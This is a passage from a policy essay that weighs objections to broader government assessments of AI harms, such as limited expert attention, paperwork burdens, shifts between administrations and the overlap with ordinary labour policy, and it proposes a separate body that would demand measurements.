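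The most serious objection to wider assessments is that they would draw attention away from the gravest risks. Few people can tell whether a model is hiding its intentions, and Cotra writes that the methods are still unsettled. If METR's six researchers at Anthropic also had to study illustrators' incomes, they would do both jobs badly. A small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe could matter more than everything on the register.

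Different experts with a separate budget could do the additional work, which answers the objection about staff because METR's team could keep its current subject. The objection still applies to executives and legislators, who have limited time and were willing to accept SB 53 partly because it covered so little. Anyone who wants a wider law should therefore avoid making the narrow law conditional on the wider one.

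Vague duties can also produce paperwork without protecting anybody. According to US government figures from the 2010s, a full environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average and ran to more than 600 pages. Companies could respond to the EU Code's requirement to search for other systemic risks by hiring consultants to write similar documents.

Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring numbers. It is easier for an inspector to check whether a hospital has published its doctors' unaided detection rates than whether it has considered their skill. Where nobody has a sound measure, as with variety in writing, a research grant makes more sense than a legal duty.

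A broad mandate also gives each new government more to fight over, which can make such duties unstable. The first Trump administration removed the US rule on cumulative effects in 2020, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and the second Trump administration rescinded the whole set of rules that contained it in 2025. A government that could define misinformation as an AI harm might also press companies to suppress its critics, which would be worse than leaving a duty unenforced.

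This problem has only a partial answer. The body could have the power to demand measurements but not to control what models may say, and its members could serve fixed terms that outlast a government. A hostile legislature could still cut its budget. That risk is another reason to keep the body separate from the institutions that test models for weapons and loss-of-control risks, so that a fight over one doesn't damage the other.

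Ordinary policy on tax, schools and labour may deal with many of these harms better than AI policy can. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator needs much the same help as one who loses it to a recession. Programmes that base help on the cause of the loss can be unfair and hard to run. The United States long gave extra support to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, but the workers had to show that trade was responsible. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

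This objection is largely right about remedies. Governments can pay unemployment benefit, retrain workers and improve schools without deciding how much of the problem AI caused. But they still need to notice the problem in time, and AI companies hold some of the evidence. A body for leftover harms could get that evidence to the labour ministry and check what the ministry did with it, without running a separate welfare system for people affected by AI.
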